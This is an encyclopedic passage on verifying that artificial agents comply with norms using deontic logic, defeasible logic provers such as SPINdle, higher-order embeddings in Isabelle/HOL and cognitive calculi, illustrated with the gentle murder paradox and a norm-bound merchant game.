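# Checking agent behaviour against norms with theorem provers and answer set programming

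## What is checked, and why ordinary logic is not enough

Norm checking uses automated reasoning to decide whether an artificial agent's behaviour complies with a set of norms. The agent may be a robot, a self-driving car or a character in a computer game, and the norms may come from traffic law, a hospital's privacy rules or a moral code. Someone writes the norms in a formal language, and a program combines them with a description of what the agent does and returns a verdict. The formal languages come from deontic logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes as the branch of logic most concerned with what follows from statements about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and about related notions.

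Norms differ from other constraints that engineers put on machines because an agent can typically violate a norm, as Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) point out in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*. A speed limit makes speeding wrong but leaves it possible, unlike a wall, which a robot cannot drive through. A checker therefore has to reason about situations that ought not to have arisen, and the best-known deontic logic handles those badly.

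### From norms to a verdict

A check takes a norm base and a description of the agent's behaviour, given as a list of facts. The norm base contains all the norms that apply to the agent and the rules for resolving conflicts between them. The simplest result is "compliant" or "not compliant". A more useful result lists the violated norms, and some tools add a proof that a person can inspect.

Theorem provers and answer set solvers do the reasoning. A theorem prover applies fixed rules of inference to premises in a formal language to determine whether a given conclusion follows. An answer set solver computes whole sets of statements that fit a collection of rules. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) describes the prover SPINdle, which marks every statement that occurs in its input as provable or refuted, either definitely or only in the absence of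 a stronger counter-argument.

Turning such output into a verdict requires a definition of violation. Informally, a violation occurs when something ought to be the case and is not. Under Neufeld's slightly wider definition, a violation occurs when the prover derives that p is obligatory but cannot derive p. For example, an agent that ought to buy milk is in violation if the prover cannot derive from the facts that it bought any. This definition covers violations that nobody recorded as such, but it also makes the verdict depend on how complete the list of facts is.

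### One action, one trace, one policy

Many of the agents in this literature use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The usual model of their world is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state-action pair. The agent tries to learn the policy, or mapping from states to actions, with the highest expected total reward, where a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less.

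A raw state may contain only a grid position and a few counters, and no norm is written in those terms. Neufeld therefore attaches labels to each state. A state label is an atomic statement, such as "attacked", that becomes a fact in the logic. If a state lacks an available label, that label is added to the facts as false. Another fact records which action the agent takes.

The smallest check covers one action in one state. The prover receives the labels, the action and the norm base, and the checker collects the violations. Neufeld's compliance function is 1 if there are no violations and 0 otherwise.

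A finite plan, or a trace of what the agent has already done, is a sequence of such state-action pairs. Checking the pairs one at a time misses norms that concern several steps at once, such as deadlines. An action that violates no norm may also lead to a normative deadlock, a state in which every available action violates some norm, and a one-step check detects this only after the agent has reached that state.

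A policy is harder again, because chance makes the same policy produce many different traces. Neufeld measures it by an expected non-compliance count:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ · (1 − compl(sₜ, aₜ)) ]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, compl is the compliance function and E is the average over the traces that the policy can produce. The verdict on a policy is a number in which early violations count more than late ones. Since compl is always 0 or 1, a step that breaks three norms adds no more than a step that breaks one. States that the policy never reaches add nothing, so a policy can prescribe forbidden actions in them and still score zero.

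### The kinds of norm

Regulative norms are obligations, prohibitions and permissions. They are usually conditional, and a common shorthand for "p is obligatory if q" is O(p|q), with F for forbidden and P for permitted in place of O. An obligation of p is violated when p does not hold, and a prohibition of p is violated when p holds. In most systems, a prohibition of p is equivalent to an obligation of not-p.

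An action is weakly permitted when nothing in the norm base forbids it, and strongly permitted when the norm base contains a norm that allows it. *Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit negation*, by Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre, distinguishes the two with different negations, reading weak permission as "there is no evidence that p is forbidden" and strong permission as "it is false that p is forbidden". The difference matters when norms are added, because a new prohibition ends a weak permission but conflicts with a strong one, and the norm base then needs a way to decide between them.

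A constitutive norm has the form "in context C, X counts as Y". It links what an agent physically does to the vocabulary of the rules. In Neufeld's example, a hospital prohibits violating patient privacy, and an agent accesses file X. The prohibition and the fact share no terms, so no violation follows from them alone. A prover can derive the violation only if it also has the norm "accessing file X counts as violating patient privacy". A checker that takes the regulative norms one at a time would miss the violation.

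Exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations look alike in writing, but a checker that confuses them returns wrong verdicts. An exception suspends a norm, whereas a contrary-to-duty obligation applies because another norm has been violated, and that norm stays in force. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) illustrates exceptions with a dog, Fido, whom one ought not to kill, but ought to kill if he is attacking a child. Someone who kills him during an attack has done nothing wrong. Its example of a contrary-to-duty obligation is that one ought not to kill, but if one does kill, one ought to kill gently. Someone who kills gently has still violated the norm against killing.

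A standard test case combines both in three rules for a holiday cottage: there must be no fence; if there is a fence, it must be white; and if the cottage is by the sea, there must be a fence. Hatschka and colleagues consider reading the second rule as an exception, "there may be a fence if it is white", but reject this reading because it partly removes the original prohibition. A white fence inland is better than a brown one, but it still breaches the first rule.

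### The pacifist merchant

The running example is Neufeld's case study, a small computer game that contains most of these norms. A merchant crosses a map towards a market, and every move must bring it closer to its goal. On the way it can extract wood from trees and ore from rocks. It earns reward for extracting resources, picking them up and unloading them at the market. Bandits attack in dangerous areas, where the merchant can fight them, hand over its goods by unloading, or try to escape, which often fails. State labels record the kind of cell the merchant is in, what lies next to it, what it carries and whether it is under attack.

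Neufeld imposes a norm base called "pacifist" on the merchant:

| Norm | Kind |
|---|---|
| The merchant must not be in a dangerous area. | prohibition |
| If it is in a dangerous area and attacked, it must negotiate. | contrary-to-duty obligation |
| While it is attacked, unloading the goods counts as negotiating. | constitutive norm |

(Neufeld's informal notation once gives the first norm as an obligation to be in danger. The formal rule printed next to it has "not in danger" as the obligatory thing, so the norm is a prohibition.)

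Every route on the map takes the merchant through one dangerous area. The merchant can avoid a second area, but the route through that area is more profitable. It behaves correctly if it unloads in the first area and stays out of the second.

Suppose the merchant is in the first area, the bandits attack, and it fights. The labels include "in danger" and "attacked", so the norm base yields two obligations, not to be in danger and to negotiate. The merchant violates both. If it unloads instead, unloading counts as negotiating under the constitutive norm, and the only violation left is being in danger. This is a normative deadlock because every action available in that state leaves at least one violation. A yes-or-no verdict would be the same for both actions, so a list of violations is needed to make the distinction that the second norm is meant to capture.

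### Standard deontic logic and the gentle murder

The oldest candidate for the job is standard deontic logic. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, set it out as ordinary propositional logic plus an operator O, read "it is obligatory that", and three principles:

- Axiom K: if O(p → q), then Op implies Oq.
- Axiom D: Op and O¬p are never both true.
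- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, so is Op.

Prohibition, Fp, is then an abbreviation for O¬p, and permission, Pp, for ¬O¬p. In possible-worlds semantics, each world has a set of ideal alternatives, and Op is true in a world when p is true in all of them. Axiom D corresponds to the requirement that every world has at least one ideal alternative.

This logic fails on the gentle murder case, which James Forrester published in 1984. Let k stand for "Smith kills Jones" and g for "Smith kills Jones gently". In *Two-Phase Deontic Logic*, van der Torre and Tan (2000) formalise the story in four premises, which are the first four lines below. The remaining lines are derived from them.

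1. O¬k: Smith ought not to kill Jones.
2. k → Og: if Smith kills Jones, he ought to do it gently.
3. k: Smith kills Jones.
4. g → k: killing gently is killing. This is true by the meaning of the words, so the logic treats it as a theorem.
5. Og, from lines 2 and 3.
6. O(g → k), from line 4 by necessitation.
7. Og → Ok, from line 6 by axiom K.
8. Ok, from lines 5 and 7: Smith ought to kill Jones.
9. Lines 1 and 8 contradict axiom D.

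The four premises seem consistent by everyday judgement, but they are inconsistent in the logic, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. A prover given this norm base could derive that any action is obligatory, and also that it is forbidden. Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 2*, a course page that goes through the same proof, adds that stopping this explosion would not be enough. Line 8 would still stand, and an obligation to kill should not follow from a rule about killing gently.

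The problem comes from the possible-worlds reading, in which O¬k is true only if Smith kills in none of the ideal alternatives, and Og is true only if he kills gently in all of them. Pigozzi and van der Torre observe that this semantics sorts worlds only into ideal and non-ideal, whereas many situations require a trade-off between violations. A gentle killing is the less bad of two non-ideal outcomes, but this logic cannot rank them.

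Writing the second premise as O(k → g) removes the contradiction but makes the norm empty. O¬k already implies both O(k → g) and O(k → ¬g), so the rule adds nothing and its opposite holds too. Nor does Og, the instruction Smith needs, follow from O(k → g) and the fact k. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) point out in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* that the version in line 2 is also defective, because a conditional in classical logic is true whenever its left side is false. As long as nobody attacks the merchant, "if attacked, it must fight" and "if attacked, it must negotiate" are therefore both true.

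The merchant's norms do not trigger the contradiction as they stand, but adding a harmless, true statement about the game can trigger it. Suppose a designer adds, as background knowledge, that one can negotiate with bandits only in a dangerous area. Axiom K and the obligation to negotiate then imply an obligation to be in danger, which contradicts the first norm.

Philosophers have not agreed on what causes the paradox. *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* (Joaquin, 2023), whose title borrows Hector-Neri Castañeda's name for the case, argues that the paradox is ill-formulated. That may be right about ordinary language, but it does not help someone who has to enter a norm base of this shape into a prover.

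Van der Torre and Tan survey the repairs that others have proposed, each of which has a drawback. One repair narrows the scope of the obligation: there is an event, it is a killing, and that event ought to be gentle. This requires a richer language that can describe events. Another gives up the step from Og to Ok, known as weakening. But the same step takes us from "Smith ought to drive on the right and not kill Jones" to "Smith ought not to kill Jones", and from the ban on violating privacy to a ban on opening file X. A third treats the conflict as a matter of defaults and exceptions, but this risks making the killing look excused.

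Another option is to make conditional obligation primitive and write O(¬k|⊤) and O(g|k), where ⊤ means "in all circumstances". The contradiction returns if the logic allows two steps that both seem reasonable. Not killing implies not killing gently, so weakening gives O(¬g|⊤). An obligation that holds in all circumstances should also hold if Smith kills, which gives O(¬g|k). Combined with O(g|k), this means that if Smith kills, he is obliged both to kill gently and not to kill gently. Van der Torre and Tan's own solution allows both kinds of step but forbids the second after the first.

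### What a usable logic needs

Checking agents requires conditional norms that yield a definite obligation once the facts are known. Engesser and Ciabattoni report that logics built on a preference ordering of worlds still have difficulty with this, although they treat contrary-to-duty cases elegantly. The formalism should also represent the norms themselves. Pigozzi and van der Torre note that standard deontic logic represents only the obligations that result from norms in a given context. A checker that has only these obligations cannot show a user which rule the agent broke.

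When an agent violates a norm, the norm must stay in force alongside the obligation that the violation triggers, without the two contradicting each other. The encoding must also be able to express the violating behaviour. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) resolves the gentle murder paradox (Smith must not kill, but if he does, he must kill gently) with an encoding in which Smith cannot kill without killing gently. A checker built on this encoding could not represent a brutal killing, so it could not flag one as a violation.

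Handling exceptions requires a logic in which new information can withdraw a conclusion. In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. In standard deontic logic, the cottage by the sea therefore falls under both a prohibition and an obligation, which is inconsistent under axiom D. The logic must also handle genuine conflicts between norms. Hatschka and colleagues use the example of a person who has promised to meet a friend for dinner when their child needs emergency help. The norm base should be able to rank the child first. If it contains no ranking, the conflict should not make everything obligatory, and the checker should still be able to compare the options by which norms they violate. Constitutive norms and strong permissions need their own rules, because the abbreviations of standard deontic logic cover neither.

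The last requirement is that a program to compute the answers already exists. Deontic logicians have produced many systems, mostly for philosophy and law. According to Hatschka and colleagues, these systems cannot handle exceptions and have no efficient provers, apart from defeasible deontic logic, which SPINdle implements.

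## Deriving obligations with a defeasible logic prover

In defeasible deontic logic (DDL), a conclusion stands if there is an argument for it and every argument against it fails. DDL adds an obligation operator, O, to defeasible logic, an older system for reasoning with rules that have exceptions. Its language consists of atomic statements such as "attacked", their negations, obligations such as O(negotiate), and rules that lead from some of these to others. It has no "or" and no quantifiers such as "every". These limits keep the prover fast but cause several of the difficulties below.

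### Facts, rules and priorities

A literal is an atomic statement or its negation. A DDL theory consists of facts, which hold without argument, rules, and a superiority relation that ranks some rules above others. Every rule has a list of conditions, which may be empty, and a single literal as its conclusion. Rules differ in strength:

- A strict rule (→) has no exceptions: "sparrow → bird".
- A defeasible rule (⇒) gives its conclusion unless something defeats it: "bird ⇒ flies".
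- A defeater (⇝) can only block a conclusion. With "penguin ⇝ ¬flies", the prover no longer concludes that a penguin flies, but it does not conclude that the penguin cannot fly either.

Rules also differ in whether they conclude that something is the case (constitutive rules, marked C) or that it is obligatory (regulative rules, marked O). For example, the rule "attacked ⇒O negotiate" yields O(negotiate) but doesn't establish that anyone negotiates.

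The superiority relation is a list of pairs such as r1 > r2, which means that r1 prevails if both rules apply and their conclusions contradict each other. It has no effect on rules with compatible conclusions.

Most norms translate directly:

| Norm | DDL |
|---|---|
| If q, then p is obligatory. | q ⇒O p |
| If q, then p is forbidden. | q ⇒O ¬p |
| If q, then p is permitted, as an exception to a prohibition. | q ⇝O p |
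| In context c, x counts as y. | c, x →C y |
| Norm r1 takes priority over norm r2. | r1 > r2 |

*Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) makes obligations and prohibitions defeasible even if they have no exceptions yet, so that someone can add an exception later without rewriting the norm. Constitutive norms are strict by default, so their conclusions are as certain as the facts they start from.

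A permission written as a defeater blocks a prohibition but proves nothing, so other norms can't use that permission as a condition. When a norm base needs a permission as a condition, Neufeld uses two rules. The rule "q ⇒P p" proves that p is permitted, and "P(p) ⇝O p" then blocks the prohibition of p. Weak permission needs no rule.

The holiday cottage shows how the translation separates an exception from a contrary-to-duty obligation. Its norm base consists of three rules and one priority:

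- ban: ⇒O ¬fence
- colour: fence ⇒O white
- seaside: sea ⇒O fence
- seaside > ban

An exception is a competing rule with a higher rank. A contrary-to-duty obligation is an ordinary rule whose condition is the violation of another rule, and it does not compete with any other rule.

### What counts as a proof

The prover SPINdle tags the literals in a theory. Δ marks a definite conclusion and ∂ a defeasible one. A plus sign means the prover can establish the conclusion, and a minus sign means it has shown that it cannot. The tag ends in C for a fact or O for an obligation.

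| Tag | Meaning |
|---|---|
| +ΔC p | p is a fact or follows from facts through strict rules alone |
| −ΔC p | p is neither a fact nor a consequence of facts and strict rules |
| +∂C p | an argument for p survives all counter-arguments |
| −∂C p | every attempt to prove p fails |
| +∂O p | p is obligatory |
| +∂O ¬p | p is forbidden |
| −∂O ¬p | p is at least weakly permitted |

The tag −∂C p means only that p is not provable. This is weaker than +∂C ¬p, which means that the prover has established ¬p.

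To establish +∂ for a literal p, the prover first checks whether p is definitely provable. If it is not, three conditions must all hold:

1. Some strict or defeasible rule concludes p, and the prover can establish each of that rule's conditions.
2. ¬p is not definitely provable.
3. Every rule that concludes ¬p, including defeaters, fails. Such a rule fails if the prover refutes one of its conditions, or if an applicable rule for p ranks above it.

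The rule that outranks the counter-argument can be different from the one that supplied the original argument. Only regulative rules count for or against an obligation, and only constitutive rules count for or against a fact.

For a cottage by the sea, the prover cannot prove that a fence is forbidden. The ban has no conditions, so it supplies an argument, and nothing definite contradicts it. But the seaside rule concludes the opposite, its condition is a fact, and no rule for ¬fence outranks it. The prover can prove that a fence is obligatory, because the seaside rule supports O(fence) and outranks the ban, the only counter-argument. Inland, the condition "sea" fails, so the ban stands, even for a white fence.

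If the designer forgets the priority, the ban and the seaside rule block each other, and the prover derives neither obligation. This is much better than the explosion in standard deontic logic. However, an owner by the sea can then build a white fence or no fence without any violation, so the result is the same as if the owner had complied, and the missing priority goes unnoticed.

DDL also avoids the gentle murder paradox. The rules are "⇒O ¬kill", "kill ⇒O gentle" and "gentle →C kill". Given that Smith kills, the prover derives O(¬kill) and O(gentle). It cannot derive O(kill), because the constitutive rule "gentle →C kill" applies only when a gentle killing is a fact, not when it is merely obligatory. For the same reason, the merchant's prover can safely include the rule that one can negotiate only in a dangerous area.

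A drawback is that, in the hospital example, the prover cannot derive a ban on accessing file X from the ban on violating privacy, so the checker has to detect that violation another way.

### From a state and an action to a list of violations

SPINdle is an open-source program by Ho-Pun Lam and Guido Governatori. For each check, Neufeld's software builds a theory, Th(s, N), where s is a state-action pair and N is the norm base. Its facts are the chosen action and the state labels, with missing labels negated. Its rules are the translated norms and a set of non-concurrence rules, which limit the agent to one action at a time. In the merchant's game, one non-concurrence rule is "fight →C ¬unload".

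SPINdle first rewrites the theory into a simpler form, and then an inference engine assigns the tags. The running time grows linearly with the size of the theory, which *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* (Maher, 2001) established for the logic without obligations. SPINdle also logs which rules it applied, which it discarded because a condition failed, and which lost to a counter-argument, so a user can trace a verdict back to the norms behind it. *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic* (Governatori, 2024) presents a second implementation, which encodes DDL for answer set solvers, and evaluates its performance on a set of benchmarks.

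SPINdle's output does not contain the word "violation". The checker computes violations from the tags, using Neufeld's definition:

viol(s, N) = { ¬lit | Th(s, N) ⊢ +∂O lit and Th(s, N) ⊢ −∂C lit }

Here ⊢ means "proves", and the set lists each violation as the negation of the unfulfilled literal.

The pacifist merchant's norm base becomes:

- obl: ⇒O ¬at_danger
- ctd: at_danger, attacked ⇒O negotiate
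- counts: attacked, unload →C negotiate

Suppose that bandits attack the merchant in the first dangerous area. The labels "at_danger" and "attacked" are facts, and SPINdle runs once for each action.

| | Merchant fights | Merchant unloads |
|---|---|---|
| Provable obligations | ¬at_danger, negotiate | ¬at_danger, negotiate |
| Is ¬at_danger provable as a fact? | no | no |
| Is negotiate provable as a fact? | no | yes, through "counts" |
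| viol(s, N) | { at_danger, ¬negotiate } | { at_danger } |

The tags thus give two violations for fighting and one for unloading, and both obligations coexist without contradiction. The definition also covers the privacy violation, even though no rule forbids accessing file X.

The use of −∂C in the definition matters in the case of fighting. No norm states that fighting counts as not negotiating, so the prover cannot prove ¬negotiate and can only show that negotiate is unprovable. A definition that required a proof of ¬negotiate would miss the violation.

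The same choice can produce false violations of prohibitions on abstract actions. If the agent leaves file X alone, the prover can derive neither that it violated privacy nor that it did not. Since "did not violate privacy" is obligatory but unprovable, this counts as a violation under the definition. The norm base therefore needs a default such as "⇒C ¬violates_privacy", which holds unless a constitutive norm overrides it.

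Neufeld's dissertation adds defaults of this kind to its norm bases. One of them concerns the ban on being in danger, which by itself applies only once the merchant is already in the dangerous area. To cover the step that takes it there, the dissertation introduces an abstract action, "enter_danger", and forbids it whenever being in danger is forbidden. Going north counts as entering danger if the cell to the north is dangerous. Without the default "⇒C ¬enter_danger", every action would count as a violation, including a step away from the bandits.

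Defaults also matter for contrary-to-duty norms, such as "if the merchant is attacked and does not negotiate, it must report the attack". The rule for this norm requires ¬negotiate to be proved, because a DDL rule cannot have "negotiate is unprovable" as a condition. If the merchant fights, the checker records the failure to negotiate, but the duty to report arises only if the designer has added "⇒C ¬negotiate" as a default.

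The number of violations also depends on the encoding. The set contains literals, so breaking two norms that demand the same thing counts as one violation. If a designer splits one duty into two differently named parts, a single failure can count twice. The counts are useful for comparing actions under one norm base, as with fighting and unloading, but they do not measure how serious a violation is.

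### The explicit-prohibition test

Neufeld's earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), uses a simpler test. An action a is non-compliant if the prover derives +∂O ¬a, meaning the action itself is provably forbidden. The theory contains the state labels and the norms but no chosen action, so one run of SPINdle covers every action available in that state. The violation-based definition needs one run per action.

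This test fails on the merchant with the norm base above. The prover derives O(¬at_danger) and O(negotiate), but neither obligation covers fighting or unloading. None of the actions available to the merchant is provably forbidden, so fighting passes as compliant.

Neufeld's remedy was to replace constitutive norms about actions with "strategy rules", which extend prohibitions from abstract actions to concrete ones. For example, if jaywalking counts as breaking traffic law, the strategy rule is "O(¬break_law) ⇒O ¬jaywalk". When breaking traffic law is forbidden, the prover can then derive that jaywalking is forbidden. The rule is sound because if an outcome is forbidden, so is every action that amounts to it. However, strategy rules make the norm base harder to read. In one of the dissertation's examples, an agent plays the arcade game Pac-Man under a duty of benevolence, and two constitutive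 norms, that eating a ghost counts as eating a person and that eating a person is not benevolent, become six rules.

Obligations do not pass down in this way, because there may be several ways to fulfil them. Neufeld shows this with a variant of the merchant's game that drops the ban on danger and adds the norm that singing counts as negotiating. When the bandits attack, the merchant may unload or sing, and only the remaining actions, such as fighting, should count as violations. The corresponding strategy rules would be:

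- O(negotiate), attacked ⇒O unload
- O(negotiate) ⇒O sing

For the explicit-prohibition test, the non-concurrence rules must apply to obligations, so that if one action is obligatory, all others are forbidden. An obligation to unload therefore forbids singing, and vice versa. This creates a conflict in the norm base between two acceptable ways of obeying the same norm.

None of the obvious repairs works. Ranking the rule for unloading above the rule for singing would wrongly make singing a violation. Removing the non-concurrence rules ends the conflict, but without them the prover cannot derive that fighting is forbidden, so the merchant could fight again. Removing the strategy rules brings back the original problem. The prover would need to derive "it is obligatory to unload or sing", but DDL has no "or". Neufeld leaves open whether some other general translation exists, but regards the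 need for such indirect encodings as a sign that the underlying notion of violation is wrong.

The violation-based definition handles the case with the plain constitutive norms. If the merchant unloads or sings, negotiate is provable. If it fights, negotiate is obligatory but unprovable, which is a violation. With the ban on danger back in place, unloading and singing each have one violation and fighting has two. The prover never has to determine which form of negotiation is obligatory, because it starts from an action and works upwards to the abstract concept.

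Neufeld's dissertation uses the violation-based definition for the merchant, but keeps the older explicit-prohibition test for its much longer Pac-Man experiments because that test needs less computation. Success in those experiments is therefore evidence that the older test works for norm bases made up mostly of prohibitions, but little evidence that it works for obligations that an agent can fulfil in several ways.

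### What DDL cannot express

The superiority relation cannot resolve some conflicts between norms. In the case of the dinner promise and the child's emergency, circumstances prevent the agent from doing both, but "meet the friend" and "help the child" are not negations of each other. A priority between the two rules therefore has no effect. The prover derives both obligations, and the agent violates one whichever option it chooses.

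The dissertation breaks such ties by duplicating an obligation. It adds an invented literal, say "help_child_2", makes it obligatory, and adds a rule that helping the child counts as achieving it. Going to dinner now violates two obligations, while helping the child violates one. This gives the right answer here, but the designer would need more copies if helping the child meant breaking three promises. Neufeld proposes weighted violations as future work.

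Permissions cause trouble when a constitutive norm links them to the prohibition. For example, a driver may not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe, and turning right counts as proceeding. Under the violation-based definition, the usual translation of the permission has no effect, because it blocks a ban on turning right, but the driver breaks the ban on proceeding. Neufeld solves this by entering the chosen action as a defeasible assumption instead of a fact and letting the permission block that assumption. The prover then cannot establish that the car turned right, so it cannot establish that the car proceeded.

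As a side effect, a norm such as "if you turn right, you must signal" also loses its condition, so a car that turns right on red without signalling would pass the check. A designer could instead write the exception against the wider norm, as "safe, right ⇝O proceed", but would have to find every wider norm that the permission affects.

DDL has no quantifiers, which makes norm bases long. In the Pac-Man game, a designer cannot write a single rule saying that a ghost in the cell above Pac-Man is within range to the north. DDL needs a separate rule for each position on the board. Neufeld's software keeps each theory short by generating these rules as they become relevant, but the general statement exists only in the code that generates them.

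The most serious gap concerns time. Neufeld's dissertation distinguishes maintenance obligations from achievement obligations. A maintenance obligation, such as wearing a helmet while cycling, applies at every moment its condition holds. The agent must fulfil an achievement obligation, such as going shopping after one's spouse has asked, at some later point. A checker can handle the helmet norm by examining each state-action pair on its own, and the dissertation restricts itself to norms of this kind.

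If someone enters the other norm as "asked ⇒O shop", the checker reports a violation unless the agent shops in the very state in which the request arrives. In the next state, "asked" may no longer be a fact, in which case the obligation disappears. A designer can add labels such as "request_pending" and "deadline_passed" to carry the history forward, but then the reasoning about time happens in the code that updates the labels, which the proof does not cover. Neufeld states that a supervisor built on DDL cannot accommodate temporal obligations.

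Some defeasible logics represent time. In *Norm Modifications in Defeasible Logic*, Governatori, Palmirani and colleagues represent changes to the law together with the times to which they apply, resolve conflicts between such changes, and discuss retroactive ones. They address which version of a norm is in force, not whether an agent has met a deadline.

No new prover for a temporal version of DDL seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, and recent work on deadlines uses other formalisms. One is GUCON, a framework whose rules match their conditions against patterns in graph data. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025) gives each obligation a start time, a deadline or both. In its hospital example, a doctor must sign a patient's diagnosis report within 12 hours of the end of the stay. The obligation begins when the stay ends and remains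 in force in every state until the deadline. A DDL theory rebuilt for each state cannot represent an obligation that persists across states.

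## Provers for first-order and higher-order deontic logics

DDL lacks quantifiers, which keeps SPINdle fast but makes norm bases long. The alternative is to write the norms in a richer logic and run a general-purpose theorem prover on them. First-order logic can quantify over objects, as in "every item of personal data must be processed lawfully". Higher-order logic (HOL) can also quantify over properties and functions, so it is expressive enough to define other logics inside it.

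### Defining a deontic logic inside HOL

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework with three layers: a deontic logic defined in HOL, a norm base written in that logic, and an application that uses the norm base. If the logic gives bad answers, a designer can replace it without programming a new prover.

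LogiKEy mostly runs on Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which checks formal proofs step by step. Isabelle includes Sledgehammer, which passes a question to several automatic provers. It also includes a model finder, Nitpick, which takes some assumptions and a conclusion and looks for a small model in which the assumptions are true and the conclusion is false.

The worked example is system E, Lennart Åqvist's logic of conditional obligation. Its models consist of possible worlds and a relation R, where R(w, y) means that world w is at least as good as world y. The obligation O(p|q) is true if p holds in all the best worlds in which q holds. E can therefore rank bad outcomes, which standard deontic logic cannot do. The best worlds in which bandits attack the merchant can be worlds in which it negotiates, even if all of them are worse than worlds in which it stays out of danger.

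To define E in HOL, the designer treats each statement as a function from worlds to truth values. "Attacked", for example, is the function that returns "true" for exactly those worlds in which an attack takes place. O(p|q) then becomes an ordinary formula:

∀w. [ q(w) ∧ ∀y. (q(y) → R(w, y)) ] → p(w)

The part in square brackets is true when q holds in w and w is at least as good as every other world in which q holds. If so, p must hold in w. The formula contains no deontic operator, so any HOL prover can work with it. The complete definition takes about 30 lines in Isabelle, and users can still type obligations in the usual notation.

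This technique is called a shallow embedding because it translates the meaning of a formula directly, without representing its syntax as data. Benzmüller and colleagues rely on a pen-and-paper proof that a formula is valid in E exactly when its translation is valid in HOL. They note that such a proof does not rule out bugs in the code. Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026) report in *Many Logics, One Methodology* that Isabelle can now check such proofs, but so far only for propositional and first-order modal logic.

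### A query about personal data

Benzmüller and colleagues test E on an example based on the EU's data protection regulation:

- Personal data must be processed lawfully.
- If data has been processed unlawfully, the controller must erase it.
- If data has been processed lawfully, the controller must keep it. (This norm comes from an agreement with the customer.)
- Peter's data has been processed unlawfully.

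They first encode the example in standard deontic logic. Nitpick finds no model, and a prover derives a contradiction in a few milliseconds. Sledgehammer then proves that the controller must erase the data, that the controller must keep it, and that it is obligatory to kill Mary, who appears in none of the norms.

In E, the three norms become O(lawful | protected), O(erase | protected ∧ ¬lawful) and O(¬erase | protected ∧ lawful). Nitpick now finds a model, so the norms and facts are consistent. It also finds a countermodel to the obligation to kill Mary.

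A data controller would want to know whether to erase Peter's data, but Benzmüller and colleagues do not run that query in E. The axioms of E imply an unconditional obligation to keep the data, not to erase it, because the best worlds are those in which the processing was lawful, and in those worlds the controller keeps the data. To get a useful answer, the user has to ask what is obligatory given that the processing was unlawful.

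But with that condition, "process the data lawfully" is no longer obligatory, because the data is processed unlawfully in every world that meets the condition. A checker therefore needs one query that omits the violation, to detect it, and another that includes it, to find the duty it triggers. SPINdle derives both obligations in a single run.

Exceptions complicate this further. For the holiday cottage, both queries must include "by the sea" in the condition, or the checker would report a permitted fence as a violation. "There is a fence" belongs only in the second query's condition. E treats both statements alike, as conditions, so someone has to tell the checker which facts are circumstances and which are violations.

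### Checking the norm base itself

Nitpick can test a norm base for consistency before any agent uses it. However, a norm base can be consistent in E and still contain a damaging conflict. If two norms make p and not-p obligatory under the same condition, both norms can be true only if no world is best under that condition. Every statement is then obligatory under that condition, because there are no best worlds in which it could be false. Nitpick may still find a model, so a designer should also test for absurd obligations, such as the one to kill Mary.

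Nitpick's failure to find a model does not prove that the norms are inconsistent, because Nitpick searches only finite models and some logics have only infinite ones. Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025) seem to have run into this problem in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, which uses LogiKEy to formalise parts of the Act. Many of the Act's duties fall on particular agents, such as providers or importers, so the researchers embedded a logic of agency and time. Sledgehammer proved most of its axioms, but Nitpick could not find a model. The researchers then added agents to a simpler conditional logic in two ways. Nitpick found models with at most two worlds for one version and only one world for the other.

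The experiments went better without agents. Lawniczak and Benzmüller encoded three of the prohibitions in Article 5 and described an invented AI system. Sledgehammer proved the expected conclusion, and when they left out part of the description, Nitpick found a counterexample.

These results show that the tools work on the encoding, but the encoding differs from the law in several places. The encoded rule against social scoring applies only to systems that public authorities use, but the article as Lawniczak and Benzmüller quote it does not contain that condition. The rules also conclude that a system ought to be prohibited, so a checker would need another rule to classify selling it as a violation. Article 20 requires a provider to act if it believes, or has reason to believe, that its system does not conform to the Act, whereas in the encoding the duty depends on whether the system actually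 conforms.

### Adding beliefs and intentions

Norms like Article 20 require a logic that can represent what an agent believes. Selmer Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and their colleagues have developed a family of such logics, which they call cognitive calculi. The work goes back to 2005, when Konstantine Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Paul Bello encoded a deontic logic by the philosopher John Horty in the proof system Athena. They suggested using machine-checked proofs to establish that a robot's action is permissible, and translating those proofs into English to explain why. *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) generalised this into the rule that a robot should perform only actions that it can prove permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans.

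The deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC) combines first-order logic with the event calculus, a set of axioms about how events change the world over time. It adds operators for knowledge, belief, desire, intention and conditional obligation. For example, K(a, t, p) means that agent a knows p at time t.

Ordinary first-order provers can produce wrong conclusions from such statements. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, and Moe is the owner of the knife. If knowledge is an ordinary predicate, a prover can replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the detective knows Moe is the killer, even if the detective doesn't know who owns the knife. The calculus's own prover, ShadowProver, avoids this by replacing each statement about knowledge or intention with an opaque symbol before it calls a first-order prover. It alternates these calls with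 applying rules for the mental operators.

### The doctrine of double effect

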